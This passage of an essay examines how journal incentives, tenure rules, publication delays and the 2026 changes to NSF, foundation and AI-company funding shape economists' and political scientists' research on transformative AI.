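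These are correlations, and tenure committees may see merits in a candidate that citations miss. Heckman, who edits one of the five journals, also grants that the data do not strictly prove that the system changes what people study. His evidence for that comes mostly from conversations over the years, in which graduate students and assistant professors have told him of one project after another "that is a great idea, but it will not lead to a Top Five."

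A rough calculation shows how much one paper on future AI might reduce its author's chance of tenure. Heckman and Moktan report that the top five journals accepted 15 per cent of submissions in 1980 and 6 per cent in 2012. At 6 per cent, a paper submitted to all five in turn has about a 27 per cent chance of acceptance. If writing about TAI halved the chance at each journal, the total would fall to 14 per cent. For someone who already has two top-five articles, a third raises the chance of tenure by 20 percentage points, so choosing the TAI paper would lower that chance by about 2.5 points, which is tolerable. An economist who wrote only about TAI would face a similar reduction on every paper, and could easily reach the tenure decision with no top-five articles. The sensible strategy is to write one paper on TAI and several on safer topics, but if most people in the field do this, it will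 have many occasional contributors and few specialists.

Connections to editors also matter. Heckman and Moktan cite research showing that authors publish twice as many papers in a journal while a colleague edits it. Those papers receive 5 to 25 per cent more citations, so editors may be good at spotting strong work by people they know. Either way, a researcher in Warsaw, say, with an unfamiliar argument starts at a disadvantage. Between 2000 and 2016, authors at Harvard wrote or co-wrote almost a quarter of the articles in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Harvard economists edit.

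### "Hard" work and important work

Good referees can turn down important papers without bearing the subject any ill will. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economists reward "hard" work and penalise "soft" work. Hard roughly means precise, with exact models or clean measurement. He says economists therefore neglect important subjects that are difficult to treat in a hard way, and he calls these omissions "sins of omission".

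Ellison's *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* models how publishing standards arise. A paper has two kinds of quality: q, the importance of its main ideas, and r, everything else, such as extensions and careful checks. Referees learn from experience how much weight their profession gives to each, but they slightly overrate their own work, and over many years this bias shifts the weight towards r.

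Suppose a study of how chatbots affect hiring scores 4 out of 10 on importance and 9 on other aspects of quality (r), while a paper about wages under TAI scores 9 on importance and 4 on r. With equal weights, both papers average 6.5. If referees give r 60 per cent of the weight, the hiring study scores 7 and the TAI paper 6. A journal with a cut-off of 6.5 would then accept the hiring study and reject the TAI paper, even if the referees were competent and honest.

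Much work on TAI is hard in Akerlof's sense, though. Growth theorists prove results from equations, and a referee can check the algebra even when nobody can check the assumptions. The bias probably does more harm to research on how a few firms might come to dominate a government, or how a country would manage the transition, because these questions have no standard model or dataset. Economists also need political scientists' help most on these questions.

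The bias against work on future AI has some justification. Referees can tell whether a proof is correct, but they are much worse at judging whether a well-written scenario is also wise. If a journal relaxed its standards for important topics, it would get more papers on them, but many would be bad.

### Publication delays and the pace of AI

Around 1970 the leading economics journals typically accepted a paper within six to nine months of receiving it. By the end of the 1990s the wait was about two years, as Ellison showed in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002). Long waits still occur. The *European Economic Review* took 22 months to accept a paper on macroeconomic modelling by Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) that it received in November 2020.

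An economist who ran a field experiment with GPT-4 at a company in the second half of 2023 and spent six months on the analysis would have submitted the paper at the start of July 2024. If the journal took 22 months to accept it, acceptance would come in May 2026, 28 months after her last observation. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and more recent progress has been faster. Even at the seven-month rate, the length would have doubled four times by acceptance, from five minutes, roughly what GPT-4 could manage, to an hour and twenty minutes.

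This supports Growiec's point about data, but he goes too far in calling all such data instantly obsolete. The estimated effect of GPT-4 on the staff would be out of date, but the economist's findings about which employees ignored the software, or how long managers took to reorganise the work, might hold for several generations of AI. She would also have circulated a working paper in 2024, so colleagues could use the results right away. The delay hurts her most in her tenure file, where the study counts as unfinished for two years.

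Theorists don't have experiments that can become outdated, but they face the same tenure deadline. Suppose an assistant professor, like Growiec, received seven desk rejections and one rejection after peer review before a journal accepted the paper. If each desk rejection took a month, the peer-reviewed rejection six months and the acceptance a year, the process would take 25 months. That is more than a third of a six-year probation for one article outside the top five journals.

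### Political science journals

*The Evolving Landscape of Political Science* covers more than 140,000 articles published in 174 journals between 2003 and 2023. The researchers found that political scientists still study a wide range of subjects, but that the discipline's leading journals have become more uniform in method. Quantitative articles rose from 70 to 85 per cent of those in the top twenty journals, and from 45 to 57 per cent across all journals. Normative theory, the study of how people ought to be governed, fell from 17 to 10 per cent of all articles. A political scientist who writes about states that no longer need workers or soldiers has no data on such states to analyse, and so competes for the small share of articles in the leading journals that are not quantitative.

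The researchers also measured novelty, meaning unusual combinations of topics. If chance alone would produce ten articles on both war and bureaucracy, and political scientists had written only two in the previous three years, a new one would score 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. In a later analysis, the researchers compared articles by the same author and found that novel ones were neither more nor less likely to reach the top twenty journals. This supports a weaker claim than the preprint's abstract, which warns that novel work "faces hurdles" at prestigious journals.

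The harm comes from timing, because novel articles do no better than others for the first five to ten years, and most of their authors have faced the tenure vote by the time the articles begin to attract more citations. The measure is based on new combinations of established subjects, so it could easily miss an entirely new subject. Environmental politics may be a closer comparison with AI. The field grew enormously over those two decades, yet its specialists struggled to publish in the most prestigious journals.

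A demand for numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because political theorists, who need none, have also been slow. In *The Strange Silence of Political Theory* (1995), Jeffrey Isaac reviewed the main political theory journals for the years after the revolutions of 1989 and found that two of 384 articles were about the fall of communism in Europe. Publication delay surely explains some of this, since an article published in 1990 was probably finished before the Berlin Wall fell, but Isaac attributed most of it to theorists' absorption in their own professional debates. If theorists neglected an event that was on television every night, they may be even slower to write about TAI, which has not happened yet.

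Political scientists can bypass the journals by writing a book, and a university press will give them 300 pages to defend an unfamiliar premise. But scholars who first published in 2014 wrote 43 per cent fewer books in their first ten years than those who first published in 2004.

### Papers that got through

The best-known exception is Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a journal the American Economic Association created for short papers. Jones asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction for faster growth, and his answer depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich.

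In a simplified version, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, so life today scores 6 and extinction scores 0. AI would make everyone fifty times richer. If the benefit of wealth rises with its logarithm, life then scores 6 + 3.9 = 9.9, and AI is worth the risk as long as the chance of extinction is below 1 − 6/9.9, or about 39 per cent. If the benefit instead levels off, so that even infinite wealth would add only 1 point, no amount of growth can justify a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent.

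Growiec and Prettner study nearly the same trade-off as Jones. The main difference is that in their model the danger can appear years after AI takes over, while in his there is a single gamble at the start. So editors' supposed fear of extinction as a topic cannot explain why Growiec and Prettner's paper had so much more trouble than Jones's. Jones needed only standard ingredients, and his model can support either caution or boldness. Growiec and Prettner added four disputed probabilities and a verdict on current policy. Jones was also a famous professor at Stanford, and Growiec thinks Jones's reputation helped.

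Less famous authors have also published on TAI. A reader who sympathised with Growiec online reported getting about ten papers on the subject through peer review after many rejections, and thought that research on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. Growiec's own *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) had already appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal from Vilnius. Other work has appeared by invitation, as in the NBER's 2025 volume, though a chapter usually counts for less than a refereed article.

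Nobody knows how many papers failed for each of these successes, or how many economists never wrote one. Still, the successes show that a persistent author can publish on TAI somewhere. Publishing in the few places that decide careers remains very difficult without a reputation like Jones's.

### New journals, faster review and credit for working papers

Growiec wants a dedicated journal and insists that it be mainstream, with an official impact factor and a listing in the indexes that universities consult. Another participant in the same discussion suggested calling it *The Journal of Transformative AI*, because a title about existential risk would sound too narrow and seem to favour one side.

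A journal for work on future AI would not reject that work as out of scope. It would not quickly help anyone get tenure, though, because even journals with strong backing take years to become established. The American Economic Association launched four field journals in 2009, and nine years later Heckman and Moktan still left them out of their analysis because they were too new.

There may also be too few people to run the journal. If it published 24 articles a year and accepted one submission in five, it would need 120 submissions and, with two referees each, 240 reports. If fifty economists work on the subject, each would have to submit more than two papers a year and review about five. Otherwise, the editors would have to accept a much larger share or fill the pages with studies of current AI. The referees would mostly be judging friends and allies, and anyone who doubts that TAI is coming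 would have little reason to take part, so the field would lose the skeptical reviews it most needs.

Special issues are quicker to arrange and borrow the standing of an existing journal. Growiec introduced one on the economic effects of generative AI in *Gospodarka Narodowa*, a Polish economics journal, in 2025, and his introduction cites *The Economics of p(doom)*. A fixed deadline makes everyone work faster, and the host journal can bring in referees from outside the field. But guest editors tend to invite people they know and must fill the issue by a certain date, which makes it awkward to reject a mediocre paper. Special issues also end, so an author whose paper is ready a year later has to find another journal.

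Faster review would help scholars on any subject. If the journal in the GPT-4 example had taken six months instead of 22, then by METR's measure the systems in use at acceptance would have been about three times as capable as the ones in the experiment, rather than sixteen times. *American Economic Review: Insights* saves time by keeping papers short and avoiding long rounds of revision. This cuts padding (the r in Ellison's model), but it also cuts some of the work of finding mistakes. In a paper about TAI, no later data will expose a bad assumption for years, so the referee may be the only person who ever checks it.

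Heckman and Moktan want tenure committees to read candidates' papers, published or not, instead of counting journal publications. More radically, they suggest moving publication to open websites where readers comment on papers in public. This would be the most valuable change for someone who works on TAI, because good research would count before an editor accepted it. But it would help famous scholars most. Economists at the leading departments already place fewer papers in the top five journals and rely on working papers, which people read because of who wrote them. Unknown authors would lose the one advantage of anonymous review, which is that a referee may not know who wrote the paper.

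Despite his complaints about journals, Growiec considers peer review better at ensuring quality than working papers or edited volumes, and he fears that without it the most exciting blog posts will dominate the debate about TAI. As a compromise, departments could extend a process they already use. They ask outside scholars to assess a candidate's research, and they could ask two of them to referee an unpublished TAI paper as strictly as a journal would, choosing at least one who does not believe in the premise. Each referee would need a few days to read the paper, and the department would have to trust their judgement over the name of a journal.

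## Grants from governments and foundations

Grants pay for the time researchers need to write papers, and for the data and assistants they often need as well. In the United States, the main federal source of grants for social scientists has been one part of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's agency for basic research. The Trump administration began closing that part in 2026. Several foundations offer economists money to study AI, but most of it is for studying AI that already exists.

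### How a grant works

A funder publishes a call that states the subject, who may apply, the maximum grant and the deadline. Many foundations first ask for a short expression of interest, then invite only promising applicants to write a full proposal with a research plan, a timetable and a budget. The university's research office checks and signs the proposal.

At the NSF, a programme officer sends the proposal to outside specialists, who usually meet as a panel to compare it with other proposals. The officer then recommends which proposals to fund. Foundation staff can decide faster, since they may consult only two or three experts, or none. After the award, the university pays salaries and bills from the grant and takes its overhead as it spends the money. The scholar submits progress reports and a final report on the results.

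A project grant ties the money to the plan in the proposal. This suits a field experiment, whose costs and dates a researcher can list beforehand, better than it suits theoretical work on transformative AI. Reviewers want to know what a theorist expects to have found by the second year, and a plan based on this year's AI may be outdated by the time the money arrives.

A grant to a person supports a scholar for some years on a broad subject, and she can drop a question that turns out to be dull. Reviewers judge her mostly by past work, so people who have already published do best. An unrestricted gift has even fewer conditions. The donor asks for no plan, and universities usually take a smaller share of the money or none. A professor can spend it on a workshop, a student's summer pay or a postdoc's salary between contracts. But donors seldom invite applications, so gifts tend to go to people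 they already know.

### What $200,000 buys

Foundations commonly allow overhead of 10 to 15 per cent of a project's direct costs. American research universities negotiate their overhead rates on federal grants with the government, and rates of 50 per cent or more are normal. A $200,000 award that includes overhead leaves $173,913 for research at a 15 per cent rate ($200,000 ÷ 1.15) and $133,333 at 50 per cent.

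Suppose a postdoc earns $75,000 a year and a predoc $60,000, and the university adds 30 per cent to each salary for benefits and payroll taxes. The postdoc then costs $8,125 a month and the predoc $6,500. Suppose also that a professor teaches four courses a year and that buying her out of each one costs $18,750. The table shows how long the money would last if she spent all of it on one thing.

| | Foundation award, 15% overhead | Federal award, 50% overhead |
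|---|---|---|
| Overhead | $26,087 | $66,667 |
| Left for research | $173,913 | $133,333 |
| Postdoc | 21 months | 16 months |
| Predoc | 26 months | 20 months |
| Teaching buyout | 27 months (9 courses) | 21 months (7 courses) |

Most scholars would combine these uses. With the foundation award, a scholar could pay for a postdoc for a year, release from teaching two courses, and almost six months of a predoc's time. The federal award would cover the postdoc, release from one course, and about two and a half months of the predoc's time.

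The university spends as much on its library and accounts office when a foundation pays the low rate, so it makes up the difference from tuition, endowment income or other grants. The US administration also wants to pay less. COSSA's *The President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for Social and Behavioral Science* (2026) reports a proposal to cap overhead at 15 per cent at the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency. Senators have drafted language that would keep the rates negotiated for 2024, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If a 15 per cent cap also applied to the NSF, the scholar in the example would gain $40,580 and her university would lose the same amount.

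### The National Science Foundation in 2026

The NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences, known as SBE, dates from 1991 and funds both economists and political scientists. COSSA's *SBE Messaging Guide* (2026), which the Consortium of Social Science Associations wrote to help scholars lobby Congress, gives these budgets by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | SBE budget |
|---|---|
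| 2023 | $229 million |
| 2024 | $216 million |
| 2025 | $150 million |
| 2026 | $50 million (from a rumoured operating plan) |
| 2027 | zero (the President's request) |

According to the guide, almost two-thirds of the money for basic social and behavioural research at universities, leaving out psychology, comes from SBE. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* puts SBE's share of social science research funding at 64 per cent. Both figures probably cover only federal money, since universities fund much of their scholars' research themselves.

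In January the NSF announced only that it would reorganise SBE from three divisions into five sections (AERA, *NSF Updates*, 2026). The President's budget request came out on 3 April. Within hours, according to FABBS's *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026), NSF leaders told staff that they intended to close SBE by the end of the fiscal year. They encouraged professors on loan to the directorate to prepare to return to their universities. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, also heard that the NSF had cancelled SBE's review panels. Clancy (2026) wrote in *Social science at the NSF* that by 20 May the directorate had made "essentially no research awards" that year.

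In August NSF announced 12 calls for basic research, worth more than $1.5 billion, but none was for its SBE directorate. McMurray (2026) reported in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* that a spokesperson said the directorate "has not been shut down" and described the changes as planning for the President's agenda. A former programme director told McMurray that the NSF had frozen hiring and was not replacing staff whose two-to-four-year terms had ended. So even if Congress restored the money, few people would be left to run a competition.

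The directorate's future now depends on a court and on Congress. Researchers and faculty sued on 9 November, arguing that the NSF had acted unilaterally and broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak (2026), in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). One possible defence is that the NSF created SBE by internal order and no statute requires the directorate to exist. However, several statutes, including one on AI, direct the NSF to fund social science.

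Congress has not passed a budget for 2027. The House committee's bill gives the NSF $7.0 billion, about 20 per cent less than now, and does not mention SBE (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate draft keeps the agency's funding near $8.83 billion, and the accompanying report rejects the closure. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. COSSA expects several of the bills, if not all, to slip into 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses (*Issue 22 (November 17)*, 2026).

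Even if the Senate's version prevails, it might not save SBE, because committee report language does not bind an agency. Under the statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, the NSF was to cut no directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level. That would have guaranteed SBE about $205 million, four times its funding under the rumoured plan.

Political scientists have more to lose than economists, since COSSA describes SBE as one of the only federal funding sources for political science. In August the NSF also dropped political science, international relations and public policy from its graduate fellowships, which help students pay for a doctorate. Economics is not among the excluded fields listed in COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). The American Political Science Association had condemned the closure in April in its *Statement on the Proposed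 Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026).

Economists also objected. The American Economic Association's *The Future of NSF Support for Economic Research* (2026) cites NSF-funded studies of AI's effects on the labour market and of why only some firms adopt new technologies. Both are useful for modelling a transition to TAI, though neither is about TAI. SBE probably funded very little work on TAI directly, so the closure would harm that work mainly by removing the doctoral fellowships, surveys and ordinary grants that keep young scholars in research long enough to choose an unusual subject.

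Foundations cannot fill a gap of this size. The fall from $216 million to $50 million is equivalent to 830 awards of $200,000, while the best-known foundation programme for economists who study AI made 18 awards in 2025. COSSA reports that under the President's budget the NSF expects its agency-wide success rate to fall from 19 to 8 per cent, so a scholar would on average write about twelve proposals for each grant she won, instead of five.

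### British and European research councils

In Britain, economists and political scientists apply to the same body, the Economic and Social Research Council. In 2025, its standard grants were for projects costing between £350,000 and £1 million, including overhead. The council pays 80 per cent and the university pays the rest, so a £350,000 project receives £280,000 from the council. A theorist who wants release from teaching one course and some help with simulations needs far less than the minimum, though a separate scheme for new investigators funds smaller projects.

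The European Research Council, which the European Union finances, offers early-career scholars up to €1.5 million over five years. This includes overhead at a flat 25 per cent of project costs, so up to €1.2 million is left for research. The council sets no topics, and winners can move their grant to another European university, which gives them some bargaining power when they look for a permanent job. Britain joined the current programme in 2024, so scholars there can apply to both councils. Americans can hold a European grant only at an institution in Europe.

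In principle, the European grant is the better of the two for TAI research, since five years leaves time for several journal rejections and the holder can change course as AI changes. But only about one in seven applicants succeeds, and the panels consist of established scholars, who are likely to apply the same standards they use when refereeing for journals.

### Foundations that fund research on current AI

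The programme closest to an economist's needs is *AI at Work*, run by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It offers up to $200,000 to early-career economists and other quantitative social scientists, including graduate students. They must run field experiments or quasi-experiments, which use an accident of timing or policy in place of random assignment. The 2026 call prioritised research on how workers cope with displacement by AI and how AI affects scientific productivity. Five partners helped to set the agenda and look for good applicants, including Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford and the economists Danielle Li of MIT and Heidi Williams of Dartmouth.

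The programme lists its 18 awards from 2025 by title, without naming recipients. None is clearly about TAI. Sixteen are plainly about current AI, including studies of retail pharmacies in Kenya, public procurement in Chile and workers with hearing impairments. The other two, one on markets designed for AI agents and one called "Artificial intelligence and Technical Progress", could be about either current AI or TAI.

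One of the sixteen, "Missing Structural Biologists since AlphaFold's Release", still comes close to it. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out slowly in the laboratory. If AI has taken over the central task of a skilled occupation, economists can find out where its members went and whether students stopped training for it. Such findings are about as near as anyone can get to data on a TAI economy, and the study fits easily within the programme's rules. The 2026 priorities leave room for more studies like it.

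The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank concerned with inequality, has paid for five projects on AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Equitable Growth announces funding for research on the impact of AI* speaks of 12 scholars but names 13, and gives no sums. All five projects are about current AI:

- Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt, David Deming of Harvard and Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis will add three rounds over three years to a national survey of how Americans use generative AI at work. The Russell Sage Foundation is sharing the cost.
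- Andres Sawicki of Miami and John Newman of Memphis will read the terms and conditions of more than 100 AI firms for clauses that restrict competition.
- Virginia Doellgast and John McCarthy of Cornell and Sean O'Brady of McMaster will compare the use of AI in telecommunications and video games.
- Adam Seth Litwin and Ariel Avgar of Cornell and Thomas Kochan of MIT will study a partnership between unions and management at Kaiser Permanente, a health care company.
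- Brian Justie and Saba Waheed of the University of California, Los Angeles, will follow AI's arrival at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The recipients are mostly economists, lawyers and specialists in labour relations. Political scientists could ask good questions about several of these projects, especially the last, which concerns what a government does with AI and its own staff. But the centre chose to study workers and competition, subjects better suited to other disciplines.

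Schmidt Sciences also funds individual researchers, at various career stages, through *AI2050*. The programme asks them to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, then to work on what had to go right. It awarded $18 million in November 2025. Most fellows are computer scientists, but they also include David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who studies public participation in decisions about AI. The 2050 horizon is long enough to include TAI, and fellows do not need to have an experiment ready to run.

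### Donors concerned with AI risk

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff take seriously the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and they fund research on politics and policy as well as on the technology. In 2017, a year before the political scientist Dafoe founded GovAI, it gave Yale about $300,000 for his work on the global politics of advanced AI. It also supports individuals in any discipline who want to study or change careers, if their plans bear on global catastrophic risks, but its larger grants go to organisations, including research centres.

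The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, held an open competition in 2015 with money from Elon Musk and divided about $7 million among 37 projects. Michael Webb, then studying economics at Stanford, received about $76,000 to study how best to make the transition to an AI economy. Heather Roff, a political scientist then at the University of Denver, received about $137,000 for research on autonomous weapons.

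Smaller donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund often pay scholars directly, without overhead, and can decide quickly. But the university earns nothing from these awards, so a department that likes its junior staff to bring in grants may give no credit for them.

Dafoe's and Webb's projects were about TAI, while Roff's was about weapons that armed forces were already developing. Three examples are too few to establish a proportion, but they contrast clearly with the 23 awards from AI at Work and Equitable Growth. Much of the difference is due to method. Schmidt Sciences wants measured effects of AI tools in real workplaces, and nobody can randomly assign companies to receive an AI system that does not exist. An economist with a model of wages under TAI has nothing to submit, however good the model is. She has to look to funders who support theory, and those most willing to fund theory about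 TAI already think TAI matters.

### Whether donors steer the field

Critics warn that if a few donors who expect AI to threaten humanity pay for most of the research on TAI, the field will come to share their outlook. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk relied too heavily on one set of moral and technological assumptions. Cremer later wrote that colleagues had urged them not to publish, some for fear of losing funding. This is one side's account, and the paper was published, but scholars who need further grants can censor themselves even if no donor asks them to.

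Donors can also shape a field by choosing whom to support. Suppose ten economists think AI could end in disaster and ten doubt it. A donor funds eight of the worried and two of the doubters, because the worried seem to be asking more important questions. Nobody changes their mind or slants a result. If each grant produces the same number of papers, four-fifths of the funded papers still come from people who agree with the donor, and those people go on to referee later papers and advise students.

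Defenders reply that these donors are paying for work that nobody else wanted to fund. Without Open Philanthropy, Dafoe's project would more likely have gone unfunded than found a neutral sponsor. Defenders can also point to findings that weaken the case for a donor's own priorities. Open Philanthropy, which treats the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, helped to pay for a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3 per cent. Participants with the best forecasting records put it at 0.38 per cent.

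The tournament is good evidence that donors do not dictate answers, but it does not show that they have no influence on the questions, since extinction was one of them. Equitable Growth's grants reflect its interest in inequality just as clearly, and two of them are about workers' say over AI. This draws little objection because economists who dislike that agenda can apply elsewhere. The worry about AI-risk donors is mainly that there are few alternatives to them. AI companies now fund economists as well, but they have a more direct stake in the results.

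Government funding used to be the obvious alternative, though it was never free of politics. In 2013 Congress barred the National Science Foundation (NSF) from funding political science unless the work served national security or American economic interests, a restriction that lasted less than a year. In 2026 the NSF promised to keep grants in the social, behavioral and economic sciences that "align with Administration priorities". Later that year it removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The American Political Science Association objected in its *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026).

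The NSF had a panel of specialists between the people who supplied the money and the scholars who received it. Applicants had to persuade these specialists, some of whom would have doubted that TAI was coming. Now that SBE's panels are gone, an American economist can still turn to foundations for work on current AI. A political scientist who wants to study TAI has few places to apply beyond the donors who fear it, and one who wants to argue that TAI would not change the balance of power much may struggle to find anyone to pay for the work.

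## Money, data and model access from AI companies

AI companies are the other main funders, and they talk about transformative AI more openly than most foundations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all supported outside economists in 2026, but little of the money from AI companies reaches theorists or students. The companies also hold records of how people use AI, which some economists want more than money.

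### Anthropic's small awards and its large fund

PhD students could apply to the programme that Anthropic launched in 2025. It offered $10,000 to $50,000 for direct costs such as data and research assistants, plus $5,000 in credits for using Claude models. It also offered advice on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's public data on what people use Claude for. Applicants had to propose empirical research that they could finish in six months, which ruled out pure theory. If the university took no overhead, $50,000 would have paid for almost eight months of a predoc's time at the cost assumed earlier.

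Anthropic no longer accepts applications for these awards. In July 2026 it committed $200 million to a successor, the Economic Futures Research Fund. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company will mostly fund projects costing $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but individuals cannot. The company says it struggled to manage many small grants at once and expects ambitious projects to have more impact.

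The fund could support about seven projects at $30 million each, or 40 at $5 million each. It could have paid for 4,000 of the largest awards under the old programme. It is nearly as much as the NSF's social science directorate had for all of 2024, though Anthropic may take several years to spend it.

Some of the questions need millions of dollars to study. Anthropic would like somebody to pay people a livable income for a long period, to learn how they would live if income no longer depended on work. At $2,000 a month for three years, each participant would cost $72,000, so $30 million would cover about 400 people even if the researchers spent nothing on staff, surveys or a comparison group. This is about as close as an experiment can come to life under transformative AI, but it would still differ from it because the participants would know that the payments end and would live among people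 who still have jobs.

This fund is for randomised trials, pilots and evaluations, so theorists have little to offer. Political scientists have a better chance, because Anthropic wants the income pilots to measure civic participation and the workplace experiments to test whether giving workers a say makes a difference. PhD students could take part only as members of someone else's team. Small awards might become available again indirectly, because Anthropic is also looking for partners to run a series of small pilots.

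### Google's scholars and OpenAI's two programmes

Google's terms would suit a theorist best. *AI and economy researchers* introduces eight scholars who each receive $100,000 in unrestricted funding, computing resources and early access to new models. Their combined funding of $800,000 is less than Anthropic's smallest award. Seven are professors and one is a research scientist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. None is a PhD student or works in a political science department, and most of their listed topics concern the adoption or measurement of AI already in use.

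Google also funds institutions. Its charitable arm gave $15 million to think tanks and universities in April, bringing the total since 2023 to more than $35 million (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). The labour economist David Autor has a three-year fellowship at the company.

OpenAI has one programme for researchers who want its data and another for organisations with policy ideas. The Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) announced in June, pays a one-time grant of $25,000 and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. A six-month project would receive $70,000 and a twelve-month one $115,000. OpenAI says it received nearly 500 applications, and the first group has 14 entries covering 19 scholars, a success rate of about 3 per cent. One of the 19, Valentina González-Rostani of the University of Southern California, is a political scientist. OpenAI gives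 priority to people who have already published on their proposed subject, so it is hard to enter the field through this programme.

OpenAI brings other kinds of scholars onto its own team. It lists three PhD candidates, from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School, as visiting researchers. Annie Liang, an economic theorist at Northwestern, is one of its three part-time economists in residence.

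The policy grants relate most closely to TAI. In its call for proposals, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), OpenAI wrote about a transition to superintelligence and required applicants to develop, evaluate or challenge an idea from its own April 2026 policy paper. In August it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the six-month projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models.

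Several of these projects address TAI more directly than anything on the lists of Schmidt Sciences or Equitable Growth. The Tax Foundation will study how governments could raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. The Institute for Security and Technology will write criteria for recognising when an AI system's self-improvement is out of control. However, most of the winners are think tanks, and a professor without the support of an organisation could not easily have competed with them.

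Two universities won grants. Researchers at Yonsei University will use AI to assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. This is political science, but it isn't about transformative AI. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore won the other grant, for software that simulates how households respond to policies such as cash handouts. Its team of two professors and two doctoral students will receive $100,000, half of it in credits (Koh, 2026, *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*).

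| Programme | PhD student | Theorist | Political scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic awards, 2025 (closed) | Could apply | No | Only with quantitative economic research |
| Anthropic fund, 2026 | Only on a team | Hardly | Yes, through an institution |
| Google scholars | None so far | Terms allow it | None so far |
| OpenAI Exchange | As an assistant | No | One in the first group |
| OpenAI policy grants | Only on a team | Through an organisation | Yes, through an organisation |

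Other technology companies also have programmes. The payments company Stripe runs a fellowship, and Microsoft chose 23 researchers to study how leading firms use AI (*New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*).

Some scholars have awards or positions from more than one company. Of Google's eight scholars, Daniel Björkegren of Columbia is also in OpenAI's Exchange, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon is an economist in residence at OpenAI, and Brian Jabarian, also of Carnegie Mellon, is a Microsoft fellow. Companies want scholars with a record in the subject, and a first award helps to create one. The number of awards is therefore higher than the number of economists the companies have brought into the field.

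### Why data can be worth more than cash

AI companies have records of what people ask their models to do, which an economist cannot collect herself, however large her grant. These records could help her learn whether accountants hand whole tasks to AI or only ask it questions. Surveys are less reliable for this because people remember such details badly and may not want to admit how much they delegate. Google built its public dataset, ATLAS, from 15 million interactions in more than 150 countries. The data cover 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*.

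Such data also help researchers publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that leading journals favour studies with large datasets, which gives researchers with company access an advantage over their peers. For an assistant professor who needs an article in a top-five journal, exclusive data could matter more than $25,000.

An economist who can try a model before its release can design and test her experiment in advance, then begin measuring as soon as companies adopt it. Her study would then be less likely to describe a system that people no longer use. Credits from an AI company are worth less to her than the same amount in cash, because she can spend them only on that company's models. With cash she could compare several companies' products or pay an assistant.

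The companies control all of this access. Under the Exchange's terms, scholars see "approved, privacy-safe" usage data after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and never see the conversations themselves. OpenAI may also test the technical skills of whoever will do the analysis. Such rules are reasonable, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, but they leave outsiders unable to check how the company turned conversations into data.

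A small error in that step can have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations are about tax returns. The company's software correctly labels 9,000 of them (90 per cent), but also applies the label to 19,800 of the other 990,000 (2 per cent). The economist receives a count of 28,800, nearly three times the true number, and more than two-thirds of those conversations are not about tax returns. She could discover the error by reading a few hundred of them, but the terms do not allow it.

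Each company also has data only on its own users. If an accountant switches from ChatGPT to Claude, he looks in OpenAI's records like someone who stopped using AI. A scholar could correct for this by combining data from several companies, but she would need permission from all of them.

Political scientists have already run into problems when relying on a company for data. Social Science One, which was set up to give academics access to Facebook data, was founded by the political scientist Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, the law professor who later helped lead the APSA task force. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team recount that researchers waited almost two years for the data and had published several papers before anyone found that it omitted nearly half the users whose political preferences were known. There was no sign that Facebook had done this on purpose, but the researchers had no other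 source to check the data against.

Companies can also withdraw access. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A scholar who builds her research on one company's data could lose the material for her next paper just before her tenure vote. Governments have more bargaining power than individual scholars, and the British government has made its own agreement with AI companies.

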